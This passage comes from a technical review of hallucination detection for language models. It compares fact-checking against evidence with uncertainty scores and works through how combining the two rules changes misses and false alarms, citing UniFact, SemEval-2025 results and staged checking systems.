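| 2Wiki comparison | 0.765 | **0.781** | **0.745** | 0.640 |
| HotpotQA comparison | **0.754** | 0.741 | 0.728 | **0.769** |
| Natural Questions | **0.763** | 0.754 | 0.705 | **0.747** |
| PopQA | 0.804 | **0.826** | **0.813** | 0.762 |
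| TriviaQA | **0.767** | 0.736 | 0.745 | **0.812** |

Uncertainty scores did better than fact-checking in four of the six comparisons on Llama's answers and three of the six on Qwen's. Several of these differences are too small to mean much, since chance can move an AUROC by about 0.02 with 500 answers. The comparison also favours uncertainty scores, because it uses the best of 13 uncertainty methods but the best of only four fact-checking methods.

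A developer has to choose a method in advance, so comparing two fixed methods is also useful. For Llama's answers, length-normalised entropy did better on five of six sets than the Qwen-based checker that searched with question and answer. For Qwen's answers, it did better on only one of six. Each method therefore won six of the twelve comparisons, and the better choice depended heavily on which model had written the answers.

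The BERT classifier's results may have little to do with the evidence it retrieved. On PopQA with Llama, the classifier reached 0.826 and the Qwen judge only 0.508, although both searched with the question alone and received the same passages. Su and colleagues had trained the classifier on labelled answers to other questions from UniFact. It may have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, which it could do without using the passages.

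### Measuring the overlap

Su and colleagues then measured how often two detectors made mistakes on the same answers. They used three measures:

- Disagreement is the share of answers that exactly one of the two detectors judges correctly.
- Synergy gain is how much accuracy would improve over the better detector if someone always knew which of the two to trust.
- Error correction is the chance that one detector is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions.

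They computed these for every pair of methods and averaged the results.

| Pair | Disagreement | Synergy gain | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncertainty scores | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Two fact-checkers | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |

Mixed pairs scored highest on all three, and Su and colleagues conclude that the two families are "genuinely complementary". But pairs from the same family are easy to beat, because methods within a family probably share many errors. Four of the 13 uncertainty scores are versions of SelfCheckGPT, and some of the fact-checkers differ only in their search query.

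A better benchmark is a pair of detectors whose errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is wrong. Let a and b be the accuracies of the two detectors, with a the higher, and let c be the share of answers that both judge correctly. The measures are then

disagreement = a + b − 2c

synergy gain = b − c

error correction = ½ × [(a − c) / (1 − b) + (b − c) / (1 − a)]

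If the errors are independent, c = a × b, so the first fraction becomes a(1 − b) / (1 − b) = a, and the second becomes b. Error correction then equals (a + b) / 2, the average accuracy of the two detectors. The detectors tend to fail on different answers if error correction is above this average, and on the same answers if it is below.

Su and colleagues report no accuracies, even in the appendix, but the three averages are enough to estimate them. Subtracting twice the synergy gain from the disagreement leaves the difference in accuracy:

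a − b = 0.428 − 2 × 0.144 = 0.140

For mixed pairs, b − c is 0.144, so a − c is 0.144 + 0.140 = 0.284. Since 1 − a equals 0.86 − b, the formula for error correction becomes

0.634 = ½ × [0.284 / (1 − b) + 0.144 / (0.86 − b)]

The solution is b ≈ 0.60 and a ≈ 0.74, which average about 0.67. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the figures below.

| Pair | Error correction if independent | Actual error correction |
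|---|---|---|
| Two uncertainty scores | about 0.69 | 0.503 |
| Two fact-checkers | about 0.64 | 0.496 |
| One of each | about 0.67 | 0.634 |

A fact-checker and an uncertainty score therefore seem to err almost independently, with a slight tendency to misjudge the same answers. Neither reliably succeeds where the other fails. In a typical pairing, both would misjudge about 115 of 1,000 answers, compared with about 103 if their errors were independent.

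The estimates are approximate because they treat the published averages as if they described a single pair, but they pass one check. Every mixed pair contains one method from each family, so its average accuracy should lie halfway between the two family averages, 0.69 and 0.64. That midpoint is about 0.67, which matches the separate estimate for mixed pairs.

A second detector can score high on these measures without being useful. If a detector that is right 69% of the time is paired with a coin toss, their disagreement is 0.50 and their synergy gain is about 0.155, both higher than for the mixed pairs, and their error correction is about 0.60. But the coin adds no information, and nobody can tell when to trust it. Simple combinations often had a higher AUROC than either method alone, which is better evidence that the two families add something to each other.

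Because the measures combine misses with false alarms, pairs of detectors that make different kinds of errors can get the same figures. Suppose that, among 50 false and 50 true claims, a fact-checker misses 20 of the false ones and an uncertainty score wrongly flags 20 of the true ones. Disagreement is 0.40 and error correction is 1. Both figures stay the same if the two methods swap errors, or if each misses 20 different false claims.

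The measures therefore can't confirm that fact-checking provides precision and uncertainty provides recall. Su and colleagues even instruct the judge in their Qwen-based checkers to treat any information missing from the retrieved passages as a hallucination, which should raise false alarms and lower precision whenever the search fails.

### Errors with different causes

If the two methods make nearly independent errors on average, one may still be much better than the other on a particular kind of error. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide errors into four kinds:

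- Wrong knowledge means that the model has learned a false answer.
- Missing knowledge means that it does not know which answer is right.
- Context distraction means that it knows the relevant facts, but something in the prompt leads it to a wrong answer.
- Unstable inference means that it can find the right answer but does so only some of the time.

In their example of a distraction, a model is asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with a group called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart. The model chooses Clapton, possibly because it links Warner Bros. more strongly with him, although both musicians recorded for the label.

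Tong and colleagues expect evidence to work best for detecting errors caused by wrong knowledge, and uncertainty scores for those caused by missing knowledge or unstable inference. For errors caused by distractions, they propose a detector that removes the most influential phrase from the question and measures how the model's preference changes.

To sort the errors, they tested whether the model knew the relevant facts and asked the original question six more times. If it knew the facts but was wrong at least five of the six times, they classed the error as a distraction; if it was wrong two to four times, they classed it as unstable inference. They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists (ScientistQA), trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (DROP). A small share of the errors fitted none of the four kinds.

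| Kind of error | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Context distraction | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

These shares are only roughly comparable because the method for testing knowledge differed between the sets. The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors on the same sets. MiniCheck is a fact-checking model that rates how well a text supports a claim. In one version it rated only the language model's answer, and in the other it compared that answer with an alternative.

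| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, one answer | 0.809 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.604 |
| MiniCheck, two answers | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Best probe of internal states | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| Phrase removal | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |

Fact-checking did better on ScientistQA, and uncertainty estimation did better on GSM8K. Comparing answers against evidence was almost perfect on questions about scientists but no better than guessing on arithmetic, where looking up a document doesn't reveal a calculation error. SelfCheckGPT, which estimates uncertainty, was weak on the questions about scientists and fairly good on the arithmetic.

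The AUROC of 0.987 comes from unusually easy conditions that a fact-checker does not have in ordinary use. MiniCheck received full profiles of the scientists, so it did not have to search for evidence. Each question also had only two possible answers, so whenever the model was wrong, the alternative was right. Without the alternative, the AUROC was 0.809.

The results also fit the four kinds of error less neatly than Tong and colleagues suggest. SelfCheckGPT did much better on TriviaQA than on ScientistQA, even though wrong knowledge, which uncertainty estimates should detect poorly, accounts for almost half of the errors on TriviaQA and only 5% on ScientistQA. One reason may be that, on these two sets, they identified wrong knowledge by checking whether the model strongly preferred a wrong answer to the right one, without requiring it to repeat that answer across samples. Some of these errors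 may therefore vary enough for SelfCheckGPT to detect them.

On GSM8K, a model can also give six different wrong answers in six tries. Tong and colleagues would class that as a distraction if the model could do the underlying calculation, even though the answers vary as much as possible. They don't report AUROC separately for each kind of error, so their results show that the better method changes with the subject, but not whether it changes with the cause of the error.

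## What each combination rule does to the two errors

Fact-checkers and uncertainty scores err almost independently on average, so a system that uses both has more information than either provides alone. Whether it then misses fewer false claims or raises fewer false alarms depends on how it combines them. There are five main rules:

- The either-flags rule flags a claim if at least one detector flags it.
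- The both-flag rule flags a claim only if both detectors flag it.
- A weighted average multiplies each detector's score by a weight, adds the results, and flags the claim if the total exceeds a threshold.
- A trained combiner is a small model, such as a logistic regression, that learns from labelled claims how to turn the scores into a probability of error.
- The fallback rule follows the fact-checker when it finds relevant evidence, and the uncertainty score when it does not.

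A weighted average can reproduce three of the other rules. Suppose the checker's score is 1 for "refuted", 0.5 for "not enough information" and 0 for "supported", the uncertainty score is either 1 or 0, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 then gives the fallback rule, because every refuted claim scores at least 0.6 and every supported one at most 0.4, so the uncertainty score affects the result only for claims without evidence, which score 0.7 or 0.3. If the checker on its own would pass claims without evidence, lowering the threshold to 0.35 gives the either-flags rule, and raising it to 0.8 gives the both-flag rule.

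### Error rates when the errors are independent

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two detectors, and f₁ and f₂ their false alarm rates. The either-flags rule misses a false claim only if both detectors miss it, and passes a true claim only if both pass it. If the errors are independent,

miss rate = m₁ × m₂

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)

The both-flag rule catches a false claim only if both detectors catch it, and raises a false alarm only if both do:

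miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of false claims and flag 20% of true ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging a claim when either detector flags it misses 4% of false claims and wrongly flags 36% of true ones. Flagging a claim only when both detectors flag it misses 36% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones.

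These formulas require the two detectors' verdicts to be independent among the false claims and, separately, among the true ones. Across all claims together, the verdicts of two useful detectors will tend to agree, because both flag false claims more often than true ones.

### The example with 1,000 claims

The earlier invented example had 100 false claims and 900 true ones. The checker found evidence on 70% of each group, and among those claims it missed 10% of the false ones and flagged 3% of the true ones. We now add an uncertainty score that misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones, regardless of what the checker finds. The table groups the claims by the checker's verdict and the uncertainty score, starting with the group that has the largest share of false claims.

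| Checker's verdict | Uncertainty | False claims | True claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | High | 50.4 | 3.8 | 93% |
| Refuted | Low | 12.6 | 15.1 | 45% |
| No evidence | High | 24.0 | 54.0 | 31% |
| Supported | High | 5.6 | 122.2 | 4% |
| No evidence | Low | 6.0 | 216.0 | 3% |
| Supported | Low | 1.4 | 488.9 | 0.3% |

If the checker passes claims without evidence, the both-flag rule flags only the group in the top row, and the either-flags rule flags the groups in the top four rows. The fallback rule flags the top three. It catches the 63 false claims that the checker flags plus 80% of the 30 false claims without evidence, for a total of 87, and raises 19 + 54 = 73 false alarms.

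| Rule | Claims without evidence | False claims caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score alone | Not used | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| Checker alone | Pass | 63 | 37 | 19 | 77% |
| Checker alone | Flag | 93 | 7 | 289 | 24% |
| Both-flag | Pass | 50 | 50 | 4 | 93% |
| Both-flag | Flag | 74 | 26 | 58 | 56% |
| Fallback | Use uncertainty | 87 | 13 | 73 | 54% |
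| Either-flags | Pass | 93 | 7 | 195 | 32% |
| Either-flags | Flag | 99 | 1 | 411 | 19% |

The second column shows what the checker does with claims without evidence before the rule combines its verdict with the uncertainty score.

Some options are worse than others on both errors. The fallback rule catches more false claims than the uncertainty score alone and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. A checker that flags every claim without evidence catches about as many false claims as the either-flags rule with the "pass" policy, but raises 94 more false alarms. Among the remaining options, the best choice depends on how harmful each error is.

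Moving from the fallback rule to the either-flags rule adds flags to the 128 claims that the checker supported but the uncertainty score found suspect. Only about 6 of them are false, so the change adds about 22 false alarms for each additional error caught. Switching instead to the both-flag rule with the "pass" policy removes the flags from the 28 claims that the checker refuted although the model was confident. This avoids 15 false alarms but misses 13 errors, and confident errors like these are the ones that most need a fact-checker.

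A trained combiner would estimate the share of false claims in each group, flag groups starting with the highest share, and stop at a chosen level. In this example, it could do no better than the simple rules that stop at the same row. It is more useful when the order of the groups is unknown. For example, missing evidence may be a sign that a claim is false, and a combiner can learn how strong that sign is. But it needs enough labelled claims in each group, and some groups are small. Only 28 of the 1,000 claims are refuted with low uncertainty, so a developer with 200 labelled claims would have about six to estimate that group's error rate from.

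The fallback rule's result depends on how well the uncertainty score works on claims without evidence, which may be harder than average. If the score missed half of the false claims in that group and flagged 30% of the true ones, the rule would catch 78 false claims instead of 87 and raise about 100 false alarms instead of 73. The checker must also detect when its evidence is irrelevant. When searching all of Wikipedia, Pavlíček and colleagues' checker usually gave a confident verdict on claims that Wikipedia could not settle. A fallback rule would have accepted those verdicts without using the uncertainty score.

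### When the detectors share errors

If two detectors tend to miss the same claims, the either-flags rule catches fewer errors than the formula predicts. Let s be the share of false claims that both detectors miss. Then, whether or not the errors are independent,

either-flags miss rate = s

both-flag miss rate = m₁ + m₂ − s

In the 1,000-claim example with the "pass" policy, the checker misses 37 false claims and the uncertainty score misses 20. If these misses are independent, both methods miss about 7 of the same claims, and the either-flags rule catches about 93. If they missed 15 of the same claims, the rule would catch 85. If the checker missed all 20 of the claims that the uncertainty score misses, the rule would catch 80, no more than the uncertainty score alone.

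Shared false alarms weaken the both-flag rule in the same way. The checker raises 19 false alarms and the uncertainty score raises 180. About 4 would coincide if the two methods erred independently, but if the uncertainty score also flagged all 19 of the checker's, requiring both flags would remove none of them.

The two detectors probably share some errors. The model may repeat a popular myth consistently and the search may find pages that support it, so both detectors miss it. For an obscure true claim, the model may be unsure and the search may find nothing, so both raise a false alarm if the checker flags claims without evidence. The near-independence in Su and colleagues' data is an average over both kinds of error, so misses alone could still overlap more.

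In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an "and" rule with an "or" rule on the same answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether an image contains a chair. Both signals are uncertainty scores, computed by treating the numbers entering the model's output layer as evidence for or against each possible output. "Conflict" is high when strong evidence points both ways, and "ignorance" is high when there is little evidence. For each signal, they chose the threshold that maximised recall minus the false alarm rate.

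| Rule | Recall | Recall if independent | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alone | 0.885 | | 0.929 | 0.851 |
| Ignorance alone | 0.906 | | 0.921 | 0.859 |
| Both ("and") | 0.866 | 0.802 | 0.929 | 0.835 |
| Either ("or") | 0.924 | 0.989 | 0.922 | 0.873 |

The "or" rule missed 7.6% of the hallucinations, about seven times the 1.1% expected if the two signals' errors were independent. Ignorance missed about two thirds of the hallucinations that conflict missed. The false alarms also overlapped. The false alarm rates, calculated from precision, recall and accuracy, were about 31% for conflict and 36% for ignorance. The "or" rule's rate was also about 36%, compared with about 56% if the errors were independent. Combining the signals therefore caught few extra hallucinations and added few false alarms.

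The same figures imply that about 82% of the test answers were hallucinated, which is surprisingly high for such a large model, so the paper may have counted correct answers as positive. The conclusion holds either way, because the overlap is large among correct and incorrect answers alike. A fact-checker and an uncertainty score should overlap less than two scores computed from the same numbers in the same model.

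### Averages and fallback in UniFact

Su and colleagues tested five combined detectors, or hybrids, in UniFact. Four of them average a fact-checker's score and an uncertainty score with equal weights, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. The fifth, a fallback pipeline, accepts the checker's verdict if it is "supported" or "contradicted", and uses an uncertainty score if the verdict is "not enough information".

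The hybrids use three uncertainty scores: length-normalised entropy, EUBHD (based on token probabilities), and MIND (a classifier applied to the model's final layer). The table shows the mean AUROC over the 12 combinations of question set and answering model, and how often each hybrid did worse than the better of its two parts.

| Hybrid | Checker alone | Uncertainty alone | Hybrid | Worse than better part |
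|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (question only) + entropy | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.735 | 4 of 12 |
| BERT (question only) + EUBHD | 0.685 | 0.652 | 0.715 | 5 of 12 |
| BERT (question and answer) + MIND | 0.690 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen judge + entropy | 0.651 | 0.688 | 0.716 | 5 of 12 |
| Fallback: Qwen judge, then entropy | 0.651 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 3 of 12 |

A hybrid had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, but no single hybrid ranked first in more than four. Because a developer has to choose a hybrid before seeing the results, the count of 10 overstates the advantage they would get. The fallback pipeline ranked first in only three combinations but had the highest mean AUROC, 0.758, compared with 0.690 for the best single method. On this evidence, it is a better default than any of the averages, even though an average often beats it on a particular question set.

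The pipeline did poorly when neither of its parts worked. When Qwen answered the bridge questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the checker scored 0.505, entropy scored 0.495, and the pipeline scored 0.496.

The pipeline's score of 0.809 on PopQA with Llama is harder to explain, because the checker alone scored 0.487 and entropy 0.585. With its published prompt, the checker outputs a number between 0 and 1, but the pipeline requires one of three verdicts, so it must have used a different prompt. Su and colleagues also mention entropy only as an example of the fallback score. Some of the pipeline's advantage may therefore come from a better prompt or another uncertainty score rather than from the fallback rule.

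Su and colleagues report only AUROC for the hybrids, so their results don't show whether combining the methods reduced misses, false alarms or both.

### Why equal weights can fail

Of the 48 equal-weight averages in UniFact, 21 had a lower AUROC than the better of their two parts. On PopQA with Llama, averaging the Qwen judge's scores (AUROC 0.487) with entropy (0.585) gave 0.539. The judge's scores were close to random on these answers, so averaging mostly added noise to the entropy scores.

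A simple model shows how good the weaker score has to be. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for true and false claims, and let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two independent scores have equal spreads and distances d₁ and d₂, averaging them gives a distance of

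d = (d₁ + d₂) / √2

If d₁ and d₂ are both 1, each score has an AUROC of 0.76 and their average has an AUROC of 0.84. If d₂ drops to 0, the weaker score is pure noise and the average's AUROC falls to 0.69. The average beats the stronger score only if d₂ is more than about 0.41 times d₁. For example, if the stronger score has an AUROC of 0.76, averaging helps only if the weaker one has an AUROC above about 0.62. For the PopQA example, the formula predicts 0.55, close to the measured 0.539.

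Averaging two scores helps less when they are correlated. If each score has an AUROC of 0.76 and their correlation is 0.5 among true claims and among false claims, the average reaches 0.79, compared with 0.84 if they were uncorrelated.

Better weights solve the noise problem. If the scores are independent and have equal spread, the best weights are proportional to d₁ and d₂, which gives a distance of √(d₁² + d₂²). This is never smaller than either distance alone, and a useless score gets a weight of zero. Su and colleagues used equal weights to show that their hybrids work without tuning, but in their discussion they argue against giving the two methods equal importance.

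Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a checker usually returns a number near 0 or 1, while most rescaled entropies fall between 0.1 and 0.3. In an equal-weight average of the two, the checker can move the average by 0.5, but entropy usually moves it by only 0.1. A developer should put the scores on comparable scales before choosing weights, then check the weights on labelled answers from the model the system will monitor.

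### Combined span detectors at SemEval-2025

Some detectors mark the false words within an answer instead of judging whole claims. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a competition in which 43 teams did this for answers by 38 language models in 14 languages. Human annotators highlighted the text that Wikipedia did not support, and the organisers ranked the systems by intersection over union (IoU):

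IoU = correctly marked / (correctly marked + missed + wrongly marked)

IoU, calculated from character counts, penalises both errors but does not distinguish between them. If annotators highlight 20 characters, a system that marks only 10 of them scores 0.5, and so does a system that marks all 20 and another 20 by mistake.

A second measure, correlation, compares the probability that a system gives to each character with the share of annotators who highlighted it.

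Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir entered the weighted "refined score" described earlier. Their paper reports an IoU of 0.358 for English, but the official ranking lists their team at 0.214. Marking every character as false scored 0.349, partly because the organisers chose answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. For Arabic, the paper reports 0.28 for its best version, compared with 0.361 for marking everything. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the spans the system marked in English, but this is not an independent check because GPT-4 also wrote the reference texts.

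The uncertainty part of the refined score may reflect only the number of tokens in a phrase, not the model's uncertainty. In the Beijing Olympics example, the phrase has nine tokens, counting the comma, and its confidence is 0.111, which is 1/9 to three decimal places. The published formula divides a value for each token by a sum over tokens, then averages the results. If the sum covers only the tokens in the phrase, the average is always 1 divided by the number of tokens, whatever the model's confidence. The competition data also suggest this problem, because they contain a raw score only for the token the model chose, and calculating that token's probability also requires the scores of the alternatives.

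With a weight of 0.6 on entailment, a one-token unit would then need an entailment of at least 0.17 to pass, while a nine-token phrase would need at least 0.76. The system would therefore flag long phrases more readily than short ones. This did not affect the Olympics example, where entailment was so low that the system would have flagged the phrase at any confidence. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir did not test the system without the confidence term, so the term's effect on the overall results is unknown.

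*SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Rykov, Olisov and colleagues, 2025) gives a better test because it reports each part separately. The evidence-based detector is Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 84,334 examples to mark false spans. It reads Wikipedia summaries found by a web search and marks each answer five times. The probability for a span is the share of outputs that mark it. The uncertainty detector is a trained combiner that uses the probability, entropy and Claim Conditioned Probability of each token and its neighbours. The final score is a weighted average of the two detectors' probabilities.

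| Detector | IoU (%) | Correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based | 56.56 | 57.49 |
| Uncertainty | 45.69 | 43.67 |
| Weighted average, tuned for IoU | 58.05 | 52.88 |
| Weighted average, tuned for both measures | 57.66 | 58.31 |

Adding uncertainty raised the IoU by 1.5 percentage points but lowered the correlation by 4.6. When Rykov and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds to suit both measures, the IoU rose by 1.1 points and the correlation by 0.8. These small gains required separate settings for each language. With one set of weights for all languages, the average did worse than the evidence-based detector alone. Rykov and colleagues list separate weights even for Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi, which had no validation data, and do not explain how they chose them.

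The tuned settings amount to different rules in different languages. In English, the weights were equal and the threshold was 0.33, so either detector could flag a span alone if its probability was at least 0.66, which is close to the either-flags rule. In Hindi, the uncertainty detector had a weight of 0.23 and the threshold was 0.49, so it could never flag a span alone. In Finnish, the uncertainty detector had a weight of 0.87. The evidence-based detector mainly changed the uncertainty score needed to flag a span, from 0.34 for spans it never marked to 0.20 for spans it marked every time.

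The paper also reports how often a system's marked text contains the correct span, a rough measure of recall. Combining the detectors improved it in six languages, worsened it in six and left it unchanged in two. It rose from 49% to 75% in Chinese but fell from 60% to 52% in English. Results in individual languages thus changed much more than the small gain in average IoU suggests, and adding uncertainty estimates did not consistently reduce misses.

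Rykov and colleagues also tried training a combiner for the final step, using logistic regression and gradient boosting, but found the weighted average more stable and effective. Training worked better for combining the uncertainty scores with one another. Gradient boosting on all three scores reached an IoU of 45.69%, compared with 43.23% for the best single score. The same group later built a system for scientific answers, described in *SmurfCat at SHROOM-CAP* (Ionov, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025). It also included uncertainty scores, but fine-tuned language-model judges were its strongest part overall.

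The team that won the English ranking used no uncertainty score from the answering model. Pukemo, Levykin and colleagues (2025), in *iai_MSU at SemEval-2025 Task-3*, gave GPT-4o a Wikipedia article, asked it to mark the errors in the answer, and then had it review its own marks. They combined six outputs by voting. In their three-output example, the outputs mark "silver", "silver medal" and "won a silver medal". A majority vote marks "silver medal", whereas the either-flags rule would mark the whole phrase and unanimity would mark only "silver". Voting can reduce random errors, but it can't correct an error that most of the outputs share because they rely on the same article or judge.

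Their system reached an IoU of 65.1%, compared with 52.4% for SmurfCat's official English entry. GPT-4o is a much stronger judge than a 7-billion-parameter model, so the difference does not show that leaving out uncertainty helps. In earlier tests on the English validation set, the team's best result without retrieval was 39.7%, and giving Qwen2.5-72B one Wikipedia article brought it to 51%, a gain of about 11 points. Uncertainty added one or two points to SmurfCat's system. Although the two gains come from different judges and languages, they suggest that improving the evidence can matter more than adding an uncertainty score to a checker that already has evidence.

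## Checking only the uncertain claims

An uncertainty score may do little to improve a fact-checker's verdicts, but it can reduce the work of checking. Checking a claim takes at least one search and a judge's verdict, while a score based on token probabilities uses only numbers the model already produced while writing. Kang and colleagues see it as a major advantage that such scores need no outside resources. Many designers therefore score every claim first and run the checker only on the uncertain ones.

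The drawback is that a claim that passes the first stage never reaches the checker. In the simplest version, where every uncertain claim goes to the checker,

share of errors caught = (share with high uncertainty) × (share of those that the checker catches)

If the uncertainty score fails to flag 20% of the false claims, those claims are never checked, so the system misses at least 20% even with a perfect checker. This share can be large; for example, *HACK* (2025) found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on questions they had the knowledge to answer.

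### Searching for low-probability text

The idea goes back to at least 2023, when Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, used it to correct a model's errors while it was still writing. After each sentence, their system takes four steps:

1. It lists the sentence's key concepts, such as names, dates and places.
2. It scores each concept by the lowest probability among its tokens. An average could hide doubt, because a model that is unsure who the US president is may give "Joe" a low probability and then "Biden" a very high one.
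3. For each low-scoring concept, it writes a question such as "Was Rick Mahler born in 1953?" and answers it with a web search.
4. If the answer contradicts the sentence, it repairs the sentence before the model writes the next one.

Varshney and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checking the first five sentences of each by hand. The share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%.

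They also report a recall of about 88% for the web check, but they measured it by checking every concept, whatever its probability. A staged system that checks only the low-probability concepts can't catch more errors than that, and it catches fewer if any of the errors have high probability. The probabilities were also a weak filter. When used to detect false sentences, a sentence's lowest concept probability had a PR-AUC of 0.623, compared with about 0.475 for a random score.

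The web check wrongly flagged 32% of the correct concepts. Varshney and colleagues consider this acceptable because their system repairs flagged sentences instead of deleting them, and the repairs made only 3% of the wrongly flagged sentences false. False alarms do more harm in a system that removes flagged claims or shows the user a warning.

### Sending only the middle band to a second model

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, use two thresholds on the uncertainty score instead of one. Their algorithm works as follows:

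1. Sample ten answers from the model. An entailment model rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each answer implies each of the others. The disagreement is 1 minus the average rating.
2. If the disagreement is below a threshold t₁, pass the answer.
3. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag the answer.
4. If it is in between, sample ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and measure the disagreement between the two models' answers. Pass the original answer if this is below a third threshold, t₂, and flag it otherwise.

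The developer chooses what share of questions the verifier checks, and the program sets t* so that this share falls in the middle band. The verifier can't correct mistakes outside that band, which include confident errors below t₁ and true answers wrongly flagged because their disagreement is above t*.

Xue and colleagues tested the algorithm on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. They paired each of five open models with each of the other four as the verifier, which gave 20 combinations. The table shows the average results with Llama-3-70B as the verifier.

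| Questions from | Largest gain in AUROC | Share sent to the verifier for 70% of the gain | Share sent for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

The verifier's work could be cut by between 13.5% and 28% while keeping 95% of the gain. The saving in total computation is slightly smaller, because the first model still answers every question ten times. If those ten answers count as one unit of computation and the verifier is ten times as large as the first model, checking everything takes about 11 units per question and checking 72% takes 8.2, a saving of 25%. A developer who can accept 70% of the gain saves much more, since the verifier then handles fewer than half the questions.

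The verifier is a second language model and retrieves no evidence, so these results don't show how much a developer could save on web searches. Even a verifier weaker than the first model improved detection, but the results were best when it checked only some of the questions and got worse when it checked more.

### Using uncertainty as the second check

ConFactCheck, the system presented in *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), uses token probabilities last. It first picks out key facts in an answer, such as names and dates, turns each into a question and puts it to a language model. In the paper's example, the answer gives 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years Argentina won the World Cup. When asked for the years, the model outputs 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the system flags the original years.

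The second step re-examines only the facts that matched. The system runs a statistical test on the probabilities of the five most probable tokens in the model's reply. If the test can't rule out that these probabilities are evenly spread, the model's uncertainty is probably high, so the system flags the fact after all.

Adding the second step improved the PR-AUC in all six combinations of model and question set that Gupta and colleagues tested. The largest gain was from 0.56 to 0.66, or 18%, and the smallest was from 0.79 to 0.80. The second step can only add flags, so it can catch errors the first step missed but can't remove false alarms.

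ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 model calls per question on one dataset, while the version of SelfCheckGPT that Gupta and colleagues compared it with used 20 samples. But neither of ConFactCheck's steps uses outside evidence, so errors the model is confident about can pass both.

### Systems that decide when to search

Some newer fact-checkers skip the search for evidence when the judge is confident. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures how strongly the judge prefers one verdict and how far its arguments for and against the claim contradict each other. If the judge is certain and its reasoning is consistent, the system accepts its verdict without a search. *PASS-FC* (2025) notes that FIRE, an earlier fact-checker, can also give a verdict based only on the model's confidence. These systems use the confidence of the judge rather than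 of the model that wrote the claim, but the risk is similar, because if the judge is confident in a common myth, the system may never search for the page that refutes it.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested how well a model's stated confidence works for deciding when to search. Their system answers questions rather than checking claims, but it also has to decide when a search is needed. It asks a model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and searches only if the confidence is below a threshold. They chose each model's threshold on separate questions. The best threshold was 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so with those last two the system skipped the search only when the model reported complete certainty.

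The high thresholds make sense because the models were badly overconfident. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 0.85, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching undercounts correct answers, though probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

| Policy | Answer quality (F1) | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
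| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search at random, equally often | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Searching only when the model's confidence was low retrieved 20% fewer passages than always searching but used 28% more tokens, because the model had to give a first answer to every question. This approach saves money only if searches are expensive compared with tokens.

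The average F1 gain of 0.016 over always searching may come from variation between runs rather than from choosing the right questions to search. On one set, the system searched for every one of GPT-5.5's questions, as the "always search" policy does, and still scored 0.015 higher.

Another approach is to gather some evidence for every claim and save money on the later steps. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) retrieves passages for every claim, uses a verifier to judge it, and then decides whether to search further. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small entailment model accepts a claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it, and a larger model judges the rest. A confident error can still get through, but only if the small model misjudges the evidence.

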